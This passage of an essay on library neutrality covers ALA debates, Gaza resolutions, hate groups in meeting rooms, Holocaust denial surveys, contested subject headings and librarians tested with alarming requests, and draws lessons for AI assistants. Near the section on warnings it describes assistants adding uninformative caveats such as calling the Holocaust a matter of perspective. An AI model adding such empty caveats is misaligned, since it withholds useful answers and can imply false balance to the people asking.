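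James LaRue, who directed the ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, spoke first in favour of neutrality. *Are libraries neutral?* (LaRue, 2018) begins in Des Moines in 1938, when citizens protested against the library's copy of *Mein Kampf*. Forrest Spaulding, the library's director, responded by drafting the text that the ALA adopted in 1939 as the Library Bill of Rights. LaRue says Spaulding thought people might need to know what was going on in the world, and he sees neutrality as implicit in that freedom to read. The example supports coverage neutrality, because a library can stock Hitler's book so that people understand a threat, but it doesn't show that the library should have had no public view of Hitler.

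Knox (2018), in *Remarks from ALA Midwinter 2018 President's Program*, calls library neutrality a myth. Knox asks whether libraries should support Black people, answers "Sure", and then asks about "Black Lives Matter". A library can support Black people by serving them as well as anyone else, and neutrality in service already requires that. Endorsing a movement by name is a public position, so it breaks institutional neutrality. But a library that supports Black people and is silent on Black Lives Matter may seem evasive to someone who sees the movement as a demand for exactly that equal treatment.

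Another panellist, Watson, argued that libraries can't be neutral because their patrons and their social environment aren't. The patrons and social environment of courts and hospitals aren't neutral either, but a doctor can still give two feuding neighbours the same care. The argument is stronger if it means that library staff come from the same society as their patrons and share its prejudices, often without noticing.

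The ninth principle of the ALA's Code, with its commitment to confront oppression, gave critics a new target. Heterodox Academy, a US organisation that promotes open inquiry in universities, published one set of objections, *Utopia in the Stacks*. It uses the example of a patron who asks for studies showing differences in intelligence between races. Pretending that Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve* doesn't exist would break the librarian's promise of unbiased service, and finding out why the patron wants it before helping would be hard to reconcile with the promise of privacy.

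The ninth principle doesn't require either. A librarian can hand over *The Bell Curve* with the work of its scientific critics, and the patron will be better informed about the dispute than by either alone. The objection still has some force, because a librarian who thought the book oppressive could cite the principle to justify leaving it out, and the Code doesn't rank its principles.

A weaker objection in the same piece is that affirming "inherent dignity" echoes a principle of Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement, and that librarians shouldn't have to adopt other people's religious principles. But the preamble of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also refers to inherent dignity, and people of many religions and none accept it.

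In January 2024 the ALA's council approved a new list of core values: access, equity, intellectual freedom and privacy, public good, and sustainability. The list includes neither neutrality nor social responsibility. At the same session, the council had to decide whether the ALA should take a position on a war.

### Gaza and the limits of the ALA's voice

The council had two texts to consider. ALA's *Resolution Calling for an Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza* (2024) proposed that the association call for a ceasefire, an exchange of hostages and prisoners, and a suspension of military aid to Israel. It described Israel's bombing and blockade as collective punishment, rejected criticism of Israel that lapses into antisemitism, and listed three destroyed libraries in Gaza City.

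The other text, ALA's *Resolution on Damage and Destruction of Libraries and other Cultural Institutions*, came from its International Relations Committee. It opens with the deaths of 1,200 people in Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, and of more than 24,000 in Gaza since. The committee asked both sides to respect human rights and protect libraries and schools, and urged governments to help rebuild those in Gaza. It cited earlier ALA resolutions on libraries destroyed in Ukraine, Iraq, Bosnia and elsewhere, and a 1971 policy against destroying libraries.

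According to American Libraries' *Council I*, councillors voted 134 to 12 to postpone the ceasefire debate so they could hear the committee's proposal. The next day, January 21, they passed the committee's resolution by 143 to 2, with three abstentions, and defeated the ceasefire resolution. American Libraries' *Council II* (2024) reports that most opponents of the ceasefire resolution considered it outside the ALA's purview.

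The ALA did speak about the war and ask governments to act, so it wasn't strictly neutral as an institution. The council was following a narrower rule, that the ALA speaks about libraries and leaves the rest to others. The rule is practical because librarians who disagree about the war can still agree that nobody should destroy a library. But it has the weakness Wedgeworth noticed in 1973, because a supporter of the ceasefire could reply that stopping the bombing is the surest way to protect the remaining libraries.

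The argument continued in June 2024, when members voted, apparently on a resolution defending anti-war protesters' free expression. Mann (2024) asked for the result in the online thread *Additional 2024 ALA Virtual Membership Meeting Documents Posted Now!*, and a colleague reported 119 in favour, 185 against and 33 abstaining. Free expression is one of the ALA's main causes, so the resolution had more to do with libraries than a ceasefire did, but it still lost.

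Al Kagan, a retired librarian and long-standing SRRT activist, tried again a year later. In *The Universal Right to Free Expression* (2025), he quotes a draft statement in which the ALA describes itself as "deeply committed to human rights" without limiting this to rights inside libraries. Kagan argued that this put the protesters within the ALA's remit, so SRRT's leaders had no excuse except fear of losing. A colleague replied that he had misrepresented the leaders' reasons, and that the dispute wasn't about whether to stand up for intellectual freedom. According to SRRT's minutes (2025), the sponsor of a more general resolution on the right to protest dropped it in June 2025.

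Meanwhile, the ALA was writing rules for such cases. It traces them to the competing Gaza resolutions of 2024 and to older disagreements about what its council should make statements about. In August 2025, a working group proposed a framework under which a statement must have a direct connection to libraries or the association, relate to the ALA's core documents, and fall under existing policy. Statements that could put libraries or their staff at greater risk require caution, but ALA leaders must also weigh the effect of saying nothing.

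Even the resolution on Gaza's libraries might not pass. The 1971 policy would help it, but the framework's checklist begins by asking for a connection to American or Canadian libraries. It also accepts a connection to a "population served", which could cover almost anyone. The council approved the framework as a trial, with any changes due in June 2026 (Tepe, 2025, *ALA Councilor Report*). Tepe (2026), in the same publication, describes resolutions from that month on ageing, library cards and library workers' rights, but none on Gaza.

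### The case against neutrality

Critics of neutrality usually argue that libraries can't avoid selecting materials and that selecting expresses values. They conclude that neutrality is impossible and that claiming it protects whoever already holds power.

Libraries can't avoid selecting. A librarian who offers five sources on a war leaves out thousands, and an assistant selects even more because it also chooses the facts and writes the sentences. But this mostly limits how neutral their coverage can be. Librarians can still help every asker equally well, and a library board can approve a book budget without publishing an opinion on the war. Librarians can also select less by showing an asker how to search for more, or explain how they chose the five sources so that the asker can object.

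Selecting sources does express values, but these can be about how to do research rather than about politics. In *Neutrality and Research Help*, a librarian at Princeton University writes that "one can be neutral about politics without being neutral about process". The librarian imagines a student who wants five scholarly sources proving that global warming doesn't exist. The librarian would offer recent, peer-reviewed work on the topic and tell the student to read it before settling on a claim, and would say the same to a student who wanted proof that warming does exist.

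Standards of process can still be political. The Belleville librarian appealed to factual authority and excluded a rival church. A rule that libraries buy only what established publishers print or established journals review sounds impartial, but it kept out most of the underground press. Samek quotes a legal critic named Baldwin, who observed that "it isn't hard to dress decisions in nonpolitical terms". Librarians can check for bias by asking whether they would apply the standard as strictly to a source whose conclusions they liked. This catches some bias, but not bias in a standard that the whole staff has always accepted.

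Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, a library can be more or less neutral. If it has nine histories from one country and one from its enemy, buying four more good ones from the enemy makes the shelf less one-sided, even though nobody can say what a perfectly neutral shelf would contain. In the 2018 programme, *Can libraries be neutral?* (Knowles, 2018) gives the short answer "yes" and the longer answer "It's complicated". A version of the essay on Simmons University's website adopts Laura Saunders's suggestion that librarians aspire to neutrality and also try to be objective, meaning that they present facts without letting their own feelings or opinions influence them.

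This is a good reply to the claim that neutrality is impossible, but people can approach an ideal only if they can tell what would bring them closer to it. A library that adds a crank's pamphlet for every serious history may believe it is becoming more neutral. Staff who all share an assumption won't recognize it as one. Another objection, which DeLooper made in 2024, is that many people want to destroy libraries and that fighting for neutrality distracts from defending them. Checking a reading list for missing viewpoints takes a few minutes, though, so this objection applies better to the profession's long-running arguments about neutrality than to the practice of it.

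The claim about power is the most serious part of the case. SRRT's side said the profession was "guilty of partisanship" towards groups with the "largest and most conservatively respectable power base". If a collection already favours such groups, calling it neutral makes anyone who wants to change it look partisan. Josey's reply to Berninghausen is strong for a similar reason. When some people have less freedom than others, an institution that promises not to take sides may leave that inequality in place.

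This can happen, so a library's claim to be neutral is no evidence that it is. That doesn't mean the library should stop trying. SRRT wanted the missing publications added, and its members pointed out that the Library Bill of Rights implied that libraries should correct imbalances. They were using the ideal of coverage neutrality to criticise a library that had failed to meet it. Without that ideal, they could still have said that the library was on the wrong side, but they would have had fewer arguments to offer a librarian who liked that side.

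The reply works less well for institutional neutrality. A library can add a missing book to the shelf, but it can't both take a position on a policy and stay silent about it. Silence does sometimes help the people who made the policy, and a defender of institutional neutrality has to argue that it is justified despite this.

### The case for neutrality

One argument for neutrality is that it lets people trust a library whatever their politics. People who think the staff oppose their views may stay away or discount the answers they get. In 1970, some ALA members worried that the public would lose faith in a profession that abandoned neutrality, though Samek cites no survey that tested this prediction. Silence can also reduce trust, particularly among people who expected support. A library that condemns an invasion might lose readers from one community and gain readers from the other, and it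 can't know beforehand which effect will be larger. The argument is much stronger for service neutrality, because giving people worse help rarely makes them trust a library more.

Neutrality also respects the asker's judgement. The person who asked who was to blame for a war may have to vote on it, fight in it or explain it to a child. A librarian who gives a verdict, or only the sources that lead to it, has made the asker's decision for them. The objection is that people can't judge well without help, and may want to know which sources an informed person trusts. A librarian can answer much of this objection by explaining how to assess the sources. The problem is harder when the evidence strongly favours one account, since leaving the asker to work that out alone isn't especially respectful.

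The third argument is about political control. If a rule lets librarians use the collection to promote justice as they understand it, the next mayor could use the same rule to promote a different idea of justice. Berninghausen had seen pressure from both the right and the left, and librarians could use a rule against partisan selection to resist either. His opponents could reply that the rule hadn't stopped libraries from excluding the underground press.

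Neutrality also protects libraries less than it seems to. People who want a book removed will rarely give up because the library also stocks books from the other side, and an official can demand a removal in the name of balance. Institutional neutrality can even make a library easier to pressure if staff think it bars them from defending the library in public. They would be mistaken, since even IFLA's strict code tells librarians to oppose censorship. Samek's history shows that fear of losing a tax exemption can also end an argument before anyone has established what the law forbids.

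These arguments support service neutrality most strongly. None of the activists Samek quotes asked librarians to give opponents worse help. Coverage neutrality is defensible as an aim, though librarians will partly miss it, and its critics have often been the ones who noticed where they fall short. Institutional neutrality has the weakest support because it depends on guesses about trust and pressure that will be right in some towns and wrong in others.

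### Hate groups in the meeting room

In 2018 the ALA revised its guidance on who may use library meeting rooms. The new wording listed hate groups alongside religious, social, civic and partisan political groups, so a library that let the others discuss their activities there shouldn't turn hate groups away. School Library Journal's *Free Speech Debate Erupts with ALA's Inclusion of Hate Groups* describes librarians arguing with ALA staff about the change and about who decides what counts as a hate group. The ALA's council withdrew the wording that August.

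Suppose a white supremacist group wants a room in a library that lends rooms to churches, a chess club and both main political parties. Service neutrality seems to favour lending the room. The group would fill in the same form and follow the same rules as the chess club, and a librarian who invented an extra rule for it would be treating it worse because of its views.

But other people use the library on Tuesday too. If Black and Jewish readers stay home that evening because they are afraid, they get worse service than everyone else, even though the library applies the same rules to every group that books a room. The library can forbid threats and harassment and enforce this against every group. That may be enough if the meeting is quiet and the door is shut, but not for somebody who has to walk past the members to reach the children's section.

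Coverage neutrality gives much less guidance on lending meeting rooms. A library that refused the group a room could still have excellent coverage, because people can learn what the group believes from its publications and from books about it. Lending rooms also does little for coverage, because it brings in only the groups that happen to apply.

Institutional neutrality can support either allowing or refusing room bookings by hate groups. A library that lends rooms to everyone can say that a booking doesn't imply approval. If it excludes groups for their beliefs, it has to declare which beliefs are hateful, and so takes a public position on a political dispute, at least where people disagree about the label. But a group may put the library's address on posters for its meeting, and the people it wants to drive out of town may read that as a position too. The ALA made this worse for itself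 by explicitly mentioning hate groups. A rule covering any group that follows the conditions of use would have had the same effect without seeming to invite hate groups.

The reference desk is an easier case. If a member of the group asks for the text of an immigration law, the librarian's answer goes only to that person and doesn't frighten other patrons. The library should still provide the text, even if it had good reasons to refuse the group a room.

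## Rival accounts, false claims and disputed names

Coverage neutrality is hardest to apply when the evidence has ruled out one of the "points of view" that Article II of the Library Bill of Rights asks libraries to present. A librarian who offers such a claim as a reasonable alternative to the truth creates false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. But a librarian who leaves out everything that seems wrong will soon leave out claims that are only unpopular.

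### Values, open questions and settled facts

People may disagree about whether it is ever right to bomb a city to end a war sooner. This is a dispute over values, so no new document will settle it. A librarian should look for the best statement of each position and can fairly give them roughly equal room.

People may also disagree about how many of the dead were soldiers. That question has an answer, but perhaps nobody has established it yet. The asker needs to know the range of estimates, who made each one and how they counted. A careful count from hospital records deserves more space than a number from a press conference.

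Finally, someone may say that the bombing never happened, despite the orders, photographs and survivors. A librarian should treat the bombing as a fact and mention the denial only when it is relevant, for example because the asker has read it somewhere.

Many political questions combine these kinds of dispute. The answer to "Was the bombing justified?" depends on values, on the number of soldiers, which is unsettled, and on the fact that the bombing took place, which is settled. A librarian can therefore be even-handed about part of the answer and definite about the rest.

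A librarian who isn't a specialist needs a way to tell an open question from a settled one. *Holocaust Denial Literature Twenty Years Later* (Drobnicki, 2014) explains how denial differs from ordinary historical revision. Historians revise accounts when they find new documents or read old ones differently. Holocaust deniers exclude documents, and to maintain their position they would have to call every document a forgery and every witness a liar. So a librarian can check whether a rival account explains the evidence or only dismisses it.

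Official accounts can fail this check too. The original indictment at the Nuremberg trials blamed Germany for the massacre of 22,000 Polish officers in the Katyn Forest, which the Soviet Union had carried out. Correcting who committed that massacre doesn't undermine the evidence for the Holocaust, though deniers use errors like this to cast doubt on it. Katyn is still a good reason not to call a claim settled just because a government or a court has made it.

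### Would librarians buy Holocaust denial?

In 1992, Drobnicki and three fellow library students surveyed librarians who served adults in the public libraries of Nassau County, New York. They asked whether libraries should acquire Holocaust denial literature and how to catalogue and shelve it. Drobnicki repeated the survey in December 2012 by emailing a link to staff of the same 54-library system. The first survey had 72 responses and the second only 23, partly because Hurricane Sandy had just damaged libraries and librarians' homes.

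| Librarians who said that... | 1992 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| they would acquire Holocaust denial material | 46% | 61% |
| they would not acquire it | 44% | 39% |
| collections should present all sides of every issue | 89% | 87% |
| libraries may acquire material of questionable accuracy | 48% | 61% |
| denial material is more offensive than other controversial material | 41% | 57% |
| it belongs on open shelves, without restrictions | 96% | 82% |

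The sample is too small to support Drobnicki's conclusion that willingness to acquire the material rose. The 61% figure represents 14 of 23 people, and it would have been 48% if three of them had answered differently. Drobnicki, Goldman and colleagues (1995) also overstated the earlier result in *Holocaust-denial literature in public libraries*, reporting that librarians would acquire denial material "regardless of outside pressures" when the librarians had split almost evenly.

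Of the 14 who would acquire the material in 2012, 11 called intellectual freedom a very important factor, but only five said the same about balancing viewpoints on the Holocaust. Most of them apparently thought that people should be able to read a denial book, even though they didn't think it supplied a missing side of the story.

The librarians who refused said the denial book lacked scholarly merit. One wrote, "We remove books that mention Pluto as a planet", and argued that books with historical inaccuracies should go too. Libraries remove old astronomy books because readers would otherwise trust them, so this is a good argument against buying a denial book as history. It is weaker against keeping one for students of hate movements, who would use it as evidence of what antisemites write.

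Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what libraries own. Drobnicki checked the county's catalogue for well-known denial works and found only one. Most respondents said patrons never or very rarely asked for such material, so the librarians may not have had to decide.

Oltmann (2019), in *Important Factors in Midwestern Public Librarians' Views on Intellectual Freedom*, uses a much larger sample. In 2016, Oltmann wrote to 3,018 public library directors in nine US states, and 645 answered at least part of the survey, which asked what they would buy if money and space were not a concern. Just over half (51.7%) would buy a nonfiction book "critical of the generally accepted information about the Jewish Holocaust" and shelve it like any other. Only 22.8% would do the same for a video containing "misleading scientific statements about global warming".

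The survey answers probably don't mean that librarians consider the Holocaust less certain than climate change. Respondents generally preferred books to videos, and the wording of the questions probably mattered even more. The video question described the video as misleading, while a book "critical of the generally accepted information" could be by a serious historian correcting a detail. A librarian with a real book has to find out whether it is misleading or a serious correction.

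The American public is fairly tolerant of such books too. Burke (2010), in *Social Tolerance and Racist Materials in Public Libraries*, analysed almost 27,000 adults' answers to a national survey between 1976 and 2006. Asked about a book claiming that Black people are inferior, 64.7% opposed removing it from their public library, though they would not necessarily have wanted the library to buy it.

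### Swan, Peattie and the marketplace of ideas

In 1984, the California Library Association granted exhibit space to a publisher of books calling the Holocaust a hoax, then revoked it. John Swan and Noel Peattie debated the incident at the ALA's 1988 conference and turned the debate into a book, *The Freedom to Lie*. Heckart's *The Library as a Marketplace of Ideas* (1991) summarises their arguments.

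Swan would have let the publisher exhibit. He had faith that truth would prevail given enough time, and he saw "no alternative to giving the individual mind the freedom to grow". Peattie would have barred the publisher because he considered intellectual freedom "bound up with other values". He warned that if librarians ignored those values, people could accuse them of racism and turn their own Library Bill of Rights against them.

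Swan predicts that truth will win but doesn't say when, and a lie can do a great deal of damage in the meantime. His argument about the individual mind is better because it doesn't depend on that prediction. Peattie's position requires somebody to decide when another value outweighs the freedom to read, and that person may be wrong or have political motives.

The incident concerned a stall, though, where a publisher can promote its books to librarians. If an association refuses the publisher a stall, people can still borrow those books. So Peattie and Swan could both be right, Peattie about the stall and Swan about a reader who asks for the book at a library.

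Swan's prediction resembles a theory that US judges and librarians have often relied on. In a 1919 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that people can best judge whether an idea is true by seeing if it wins acceptance "in the competition of the market". Heckart argues that American librarians adopted this "marketplace of ideas" theory with the 1939 Library Bill of Rights without fully understanding its weaknesses.

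One weakness is that rich and powerful people can dominate an open market. Librarians have therefore promised to seek out unorthodox material that the market neglects. They have also promised to be neutral, and Heckart finds little guidance on how to do both. The theory also assumes that people choose ideas rationally, when fear and loyalty often matter more. And anyone who accepts whatever outcome the market produces has to accept that Nazi antisemitism might win. Heckart thinks this leaves librarians "defending a process with seemingly no ethical or moral content".

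Heckart still wants libraries to provide access to such ideas, but for different reasons. People need to encounter a wide range of ideas to govern themselves, and judging ideas for themselves, including false ones, helps them grow and take control of their lives. These are better reasons to lend someone a denial book, because they hold even if the lie is gaining believers. They also suggest, though Heckart doesn't say so, that the library shouldn't present the book as accepted history, because the reader would then learn nothing about judging false claims.

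### Lending a false book and vouching for it

A librarian who fetches a Holocaust denial book for a reader who requested it by title is confirming only that it is the requested book. Including it on a list called "Histories of the Holocaust" would falsely present it as a work of history.

The right answer depends on the question. If someone asks for a Holocaust denial book by title, the librarian should find it, or borrow it from another library if possible. If someone asks "Did the Holocaust happen?", the librarian should offer sources showing that it did, and doesn't need to include a denier for balance. A student who asks what deniers claim needs the deniers' arguments, attributed by name, and historians' replies. A denial book may be useful to that student, but only as evidence about deniers.

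A library can also lend a book credibility by where it shelves it. Drobnicki gives the example of Walter Sanning's *The Dissolution of Eastern European Jewry*, which argues that the Jews said to have died in the Holocaust had disappeared into Soviet territory. Cataloguers listed it under "Jews—Europe, Eastern—History", so someone browsing that subject had no warning that it was denial literature. The Library of Congress created separate shelf numbers for denial literature and for books about denial in 1995 and 1996, and the Dewey system added a number for denial in 2003.

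Libraries often left older records unchanged. Debra Spidal, whose 2012 study Drobnicki cites, looked up five well-known denial works in the catalogues of large research libraries. About 62% of the titles were still among the Holocaust histories, and readers could find only 36% under the heading for denial literature. In the second Nassau survey, most librarians didn't think libraries should have to update old subject headings when new ones appeared. They were probably thinking of the work involved, but a reader who finds Sanning among the histories can't tell whether the library lacks the staff to change the record or considers him a historian.

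An assistant usually has no book to hand over, so it explains what Holocaust deniers say in its own words. It needs to make clear whose claims they are and say in the same answer what the evidence shows. "Deniers claim that the missing Jews moved to Soviet territory, but Nazi records and survivors' testimony document their murder" does both. An answer that presents the claim and the facts under the headings "View A" and "View B" is false balance even if every sentence in it is accurate.

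### When a warning becomes a prejudicial label

The ALA has had a policy on labels since 1951. The current version, *Labeling and Rating Systems* (2025), distinguishes directional aids, which help people find things, from prejudicial labels, which librarians or others use to influence people's opinions or restrict access. The ALA regards prejudicial labelling as a form of censorship and adds, "Even labels with good intentions can have this effect."

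The ALA's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* (2019) defines a neutral directional aid as one that "gives information while not persuading a patron to a particular point of view". The ALA accepts a "Mystery" sticker but not a cross on Christian novels, particularly if no other religion gets a symbol, because the cross suggests that the library prefers Christianity. It also rejects "contains mild violence" in a catalogue record, because adding the phrase assumes that everyone in the community objects to the same things. Libraries may include book reviews in the catalogue if they choose them without favouring a viewpoint.

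Most librarians seem to support the general rule. In Oltmann's survey, 76.9% disagreed that libraries should put warnings on material that may offend, and 6.2% agreed.

The heading "Holocaust denial literature" is a difficult case for this policy. It helps people find the books, but it will also lower most readers' opinion of them, and a denier would call it prejudicial. It is defensible because it accurately describes what the books do. Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* that if cataloguers went only by what the author intended, these books would get the ordinary heading for the Holocaust, which would lend them legitimacy. Accurate information can be persuasive, so a label that affects opinion isn't always prejudicial, and the ALA's definition doesn't quite allow for this.

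A warning in an answer raises the same problem. Suppose someone asks for a government's account of how a war began, and in that account soldiers found a village empty. The helper could add, "This source contains harmful propaganda," but that gives the asker a judgment of the source and nothing to check. If the helper instead writes, "This is the foreign ministry's version. Satellite images from that morning show people in the village," the asker knows where the account came from and which claim is disputed, and can look at the images.

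The second warning might still be a bad sticker to put on a book, because every reader would see it, whether or not they wanted help. In an answer to one person, it is closer to RUSA's 2023 guidelines, under which librarians should help people assess information for accuracy. Under the ALA's rule for ratings, a library that includes a rating in its catalogue must make clear who gave it. A helper who writes "experts dispute this" should likewise say which experts.

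Assistants often add general caveats, such as "this is a sensitive topic with many perspectives", which give the asker no new information. Such a caveat can also do harm when the topic is the Holocaust, because it suggests that whether the Holocaust happened is a matter of perspective.

### How a catalogue takes sides by naming things

Librarians can be careful about their sources and warnings and still take a side in the name they use for a subject. A subject heading is the standard phrase a catalogue uses for all works on a topic, whatever terms those works use. Cataloguers pick one phrase and turn the alternatives into cross-references to it. Libraries in many countries use the Library of Congress's headings, so its choices have a wide effect.

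The Library of Congress tells cataloguers to use "neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology" but doesn't define neutrality. Bailund and colleagues studied subject heading proposals that the Library rejected between 2005 and 2024. In 2008 it rejected "Water scarcity" because "Water-supply" didn't require a judgement about how much water there was. In 2017 it rejected "Genocide denial", reasoning that a book about denying genocide still discusses genocide. As a result, readers looking for books on the denial of another genocide have no heading like the one for Holocaust denial.

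Bailund and colleagues argue that the Library of Congress has used neutrality to keep out subject headings that name prejudice, and they want the Library to judge proposals by equity instead. They looked mainly at rejections, so they can't say how often similar proposals succeeded. Their examples show that a bland heading can hide a subject from people looking for it. But "equity" also needs a definition, and cataloguers with different politics would define it differently.

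The Library of Congress agreed in 2016 to drop the subject heading "Illegal aliens" but backed down under pressure from Congress. In November 2021 it announced a replacement. According to *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*, a notice from the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), cataloguers would now use "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" together.

ALA's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) quotes the association's president, who called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing". Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the change "politically motivated", according to Daily Kos' *Ted Cruz throws fit over Library of Congress decision* (2021), a hostile account of their letter. Defenders of the old heading could add that US immigration law uses the word "alien". Some librarians were unhappy that the new heading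 kept the word "illegal" when their colleagues had recommended "Undocumented immigrants".

All of these phrases favour a side. "Illegal aliens" describes the person as illegal, "illegal immigration" describes the act as illegal, and "undocumented immigrants" makes the problem sound like missing paperwork. A cataloguer still has to choose one, and keeping the oldest isn't neutral either.

**"Gulf of America".** In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename the Gulf of Mexico. ACRLog's *Library of Congress* (2026), by the cataloguer Violet Fox, reports that on February 18 the Library of Congress announced a plan to change its headings and accepted comments only until the end of that day, instead of for the usual three weeks. It made the change in mid-March.

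An ALA committee on subject headings objected that the changes were "not based on literary warrant, but political concerns", in a letter that the blog Stephen's Lighthouse reprinted. Literary warrant means that published works use the term or need the heading, and "Gulf of America" was less than a month old. The Library of Congress replied that it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names. Fox notes that the Library's manual also tells cataloguers to consult other authorities, and that the Library already departs from the board's usage by writing "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom".

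The Library of Congress moved even faster in 2026. On August 27, Trump ordered Lake Ontario renamed "Lake America." The Library scheduled the new heading on September 3 and approved it on September 11. It published the proposal without a comment period and cited a 1947 law on standardizing geographic names.

Deferring to an official board saves cataloguers from having to argue over every river and mountain. The rule works well while the board follows established usage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026) explains that the board normally decides names for federal use, but that presidents and Congress have sometimes directed a change. When a president does so during a dispute with a neighbouring country, a library that automatically adopts the new name has adopted one government's position.

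The editor of the Online Books Page, a free catalogue of books on the web, decided to keep the heading "Lake Ontario" rather than adopt "Lake America". In Everybody's Libraries, the editor asks whether readers will search for the name, whether it respects the people connected with the place, and whether it matches what other libraries use. Only the last question favoured "Lake America", and software can now translate between different libraries' headings.

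These tests can conflict. Many people searched for the phrase "illegal aliens", and many others found it insulting. In that case the catalogue can use one name as the heading and direct readers to it from the other. The Library of Congress (2025) kept the old Gulf of Mexico headings as cross-references, and the mapmaker Rand McNally (2026) prints the lake's former name in parentheses where there is room.

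**The war in Gaza.** Iman Dagher of UCLA and a colleague proposed the subject heading "Gaza War, 2023-" in December 2023. In the email thread *New LCSH for the war in Gaza*, the colleague explains that few books on the war existed yet, so they relied more on what English-language news outlets called it. *Roger's Subject headings tentative monthly list 2402* (2024) reproduces an official list of proposals that includes "Gaza War, 2023", with "Israel-Gaza War" and "Israel-Hamas War" as cross-references. A few months later, in *Roger's Subject headings tentative monthly list 2406*, the same record number had the heading "Israel-Hamas War, 2023-".

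That second name became the official one. "Gaza War" names the place where most of the fighting happened and doesn't mention Israel. "Israel-Hamas War" implies that Israel is fighting an armed group and not the people of Gaza, which is part of what the two sides dispute. According to the official usage note, which a librarian quotes in *Subject heading question, current war* (2024), the heading covers military actions that "resulted from the Hamas attack on Israel". This is a reasonable way to mark the start of the war, but it also starts the story on October 7, 2023, and many Palestinians would start it decades earlier.

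The names news outlets use are also disputed. In *The Phrase ‘Israel’s War in Gaza’ Is Anti-Israel Propaganda* (2024), the Middle East Forum, a pro-Israel think tank, accuses journalists of choosing a name that blames Israel and excuses Hamas. Every name may have critics, so a librarian or assistant should probably use a common one, mention another if it would help the asker search, and avoid correcting the name the asker used.

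### "I only want the strongest case for one side"

Suppose a student asks for the strongest case for Israel in the Gaza war and adds, "I don't need the other side." Later, another student uses the same words to ask for the strongest case for the Palestinians.

The best argument for giving each student exactly that is that they have said what they need. Their teacher may have assigned them that side for a debate, or they may have grown up hearing the other side and now want to understand this one. Adding a rebuttal they didn't ask for treats them as if they can't handle an argument. Librarians are also more likely to feel that a rebuttal is necessary when they dislike the side the student asked for.

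The best argument for including other views is that people can't ask for what they don't know exists. A student who has heard only one side may believe that the other has no serious case, and a persuasive answer from a trusted helper would reinforce that belief. A librarian could also cite Article II. Leaving someone with half the argument about a war in which tens of thousands of people have died is a serious failure.

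These duties conflict less than they seem to, because a case is only strong if it can withstand the best objections. A student arguing for Israel will have to address the number of civilians killed in Gaza, and one arguing for the Palestinians will have to address the killings and kidnappings of October 7. The librarian can include sources in which each side's best advocates answer those points. The student then meets the other side's best arguments as part of the help they asked for.

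Neither case should include falsehoods. How much danger a state may impose on foreign civilians to protect its own is a question of values, and each student can have the best argument for their side. The proportion of the dead who were fighters is disputed, so the student should know where a figure comes from and that others contest it. It is settled fact that Hamas killed civilians on October 7 and that Israeli attacks have killed civilians in Gaza. If a student wants sources denying either one to use as evidence, the librarian should say that the claim is false and suggest a better argument.

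The names of the war are useful search terms. Someone who searches for "Swords of Iron", Israel's name for its military operation, will probably find different authors from someone who searches for "Gaza genocide". A librarian can tell each student which terms their side's writers use without endorsing the terms. Students who get curious can later search for the other side's terms.

University libraries often publish research guides, web pages of recommended sources on a subject. A guide to the war has to cover the main positions because the librarian who writes it doesn't know who will read it or why. At the desk, the student has already explained what they want, so the librarian has less reason to hand over everything and can easily offer the rest by sharing the guide.

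On balance, the librarian should give the student the case they asked for, with the hardest objections to it and the best replies. The librarian should say in one sentence that this is one side's case, and can offer the opposing case in another. An assistant should do the same, and shouldn't follow a page of argument with a page of unrequested rebuttal. The second student should get the same treatment, with an equally strong case and an equally short note about the other side.

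## Judging why someone is asking

A student who wants the best case for one side in a war seldom worries a librarian, but someone who asks for a mass killer's manifesto might. Most people who want to read it are probably students, journalists or people who saw it mentioned in the news, but a few may admire the killer, and one of them may want to copy the attack. In a reference interview, a librarian asks about purpose to improve the search. A suspicious librarian also uses the answer to decide whether to help.

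### Librarians tested with alarming requests

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, published the best-known test of how librarians react to such requests. Rootes (2003) describes the design in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach*. Hauptman visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to seem like a person of questionable character. After making sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, he asked for information on making an explosive, and then asked whether it could blow up a suburban house. Crowe and Anthes report in *The Academic Librarian and Information Technology* that none of the librarians declined to help on ethical grounds.

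Robert Dowd repeated the experiment around 1990 with a request for information that could lead to drug abuse. *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* (Ball and Oppenheim, 2005) reports that the librarians' responses varied but nobody categorically refused.

Librarians were similarly willing to help Hauptman and Dowd, but Hauptman thought they had neglected their duty to society, while Dowd thought they were right not to judge the request. The tests recorded how librarians responded, which can't settle how they should respond. The requests also carried different risks. Drug users mainly risk their own health, but a bomb can kill anyone in the house, so it would be consistent to agree with Dowd about drugs and with Hauptman about explosives.

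For *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (2001), Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues sent researchers to public libraries in Slovenia to ask for material on suicide, necrophilia and photographs of corpses. They assessed what the librarians said, how they behaved, and how good and suitable the material was. The librarians weren't shocked and didn't seem to notice an ethical dilemma. Južnič and colleagues concluded that the problem was the quality of the reference service, not ethics.

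In *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias*, Van Otterlo (2018) admires these librarians for providing information without judging anyone. But the passage he quotes from the study is less flattering, since it says they met the need "as much as they felt inclined to do so". Good service on suicide also requires more than calm, because the asker may be writing an essay or may be in danger. A librarian who can't tell which can find the material and also kindly mention where people can get help.

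All of the testers were harmless. Hauptman was a library scholar doing research, so a librarian who refused him because he looked dangerous would have been wrong about him, however sensible the refusal seemed. Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, points out that the librarians couldn't have known whether he was a bomber or an author writing a thriller. The tests therefore show that librarians rarely refuse suspicious-looking people, but not how often such people are dangerous.

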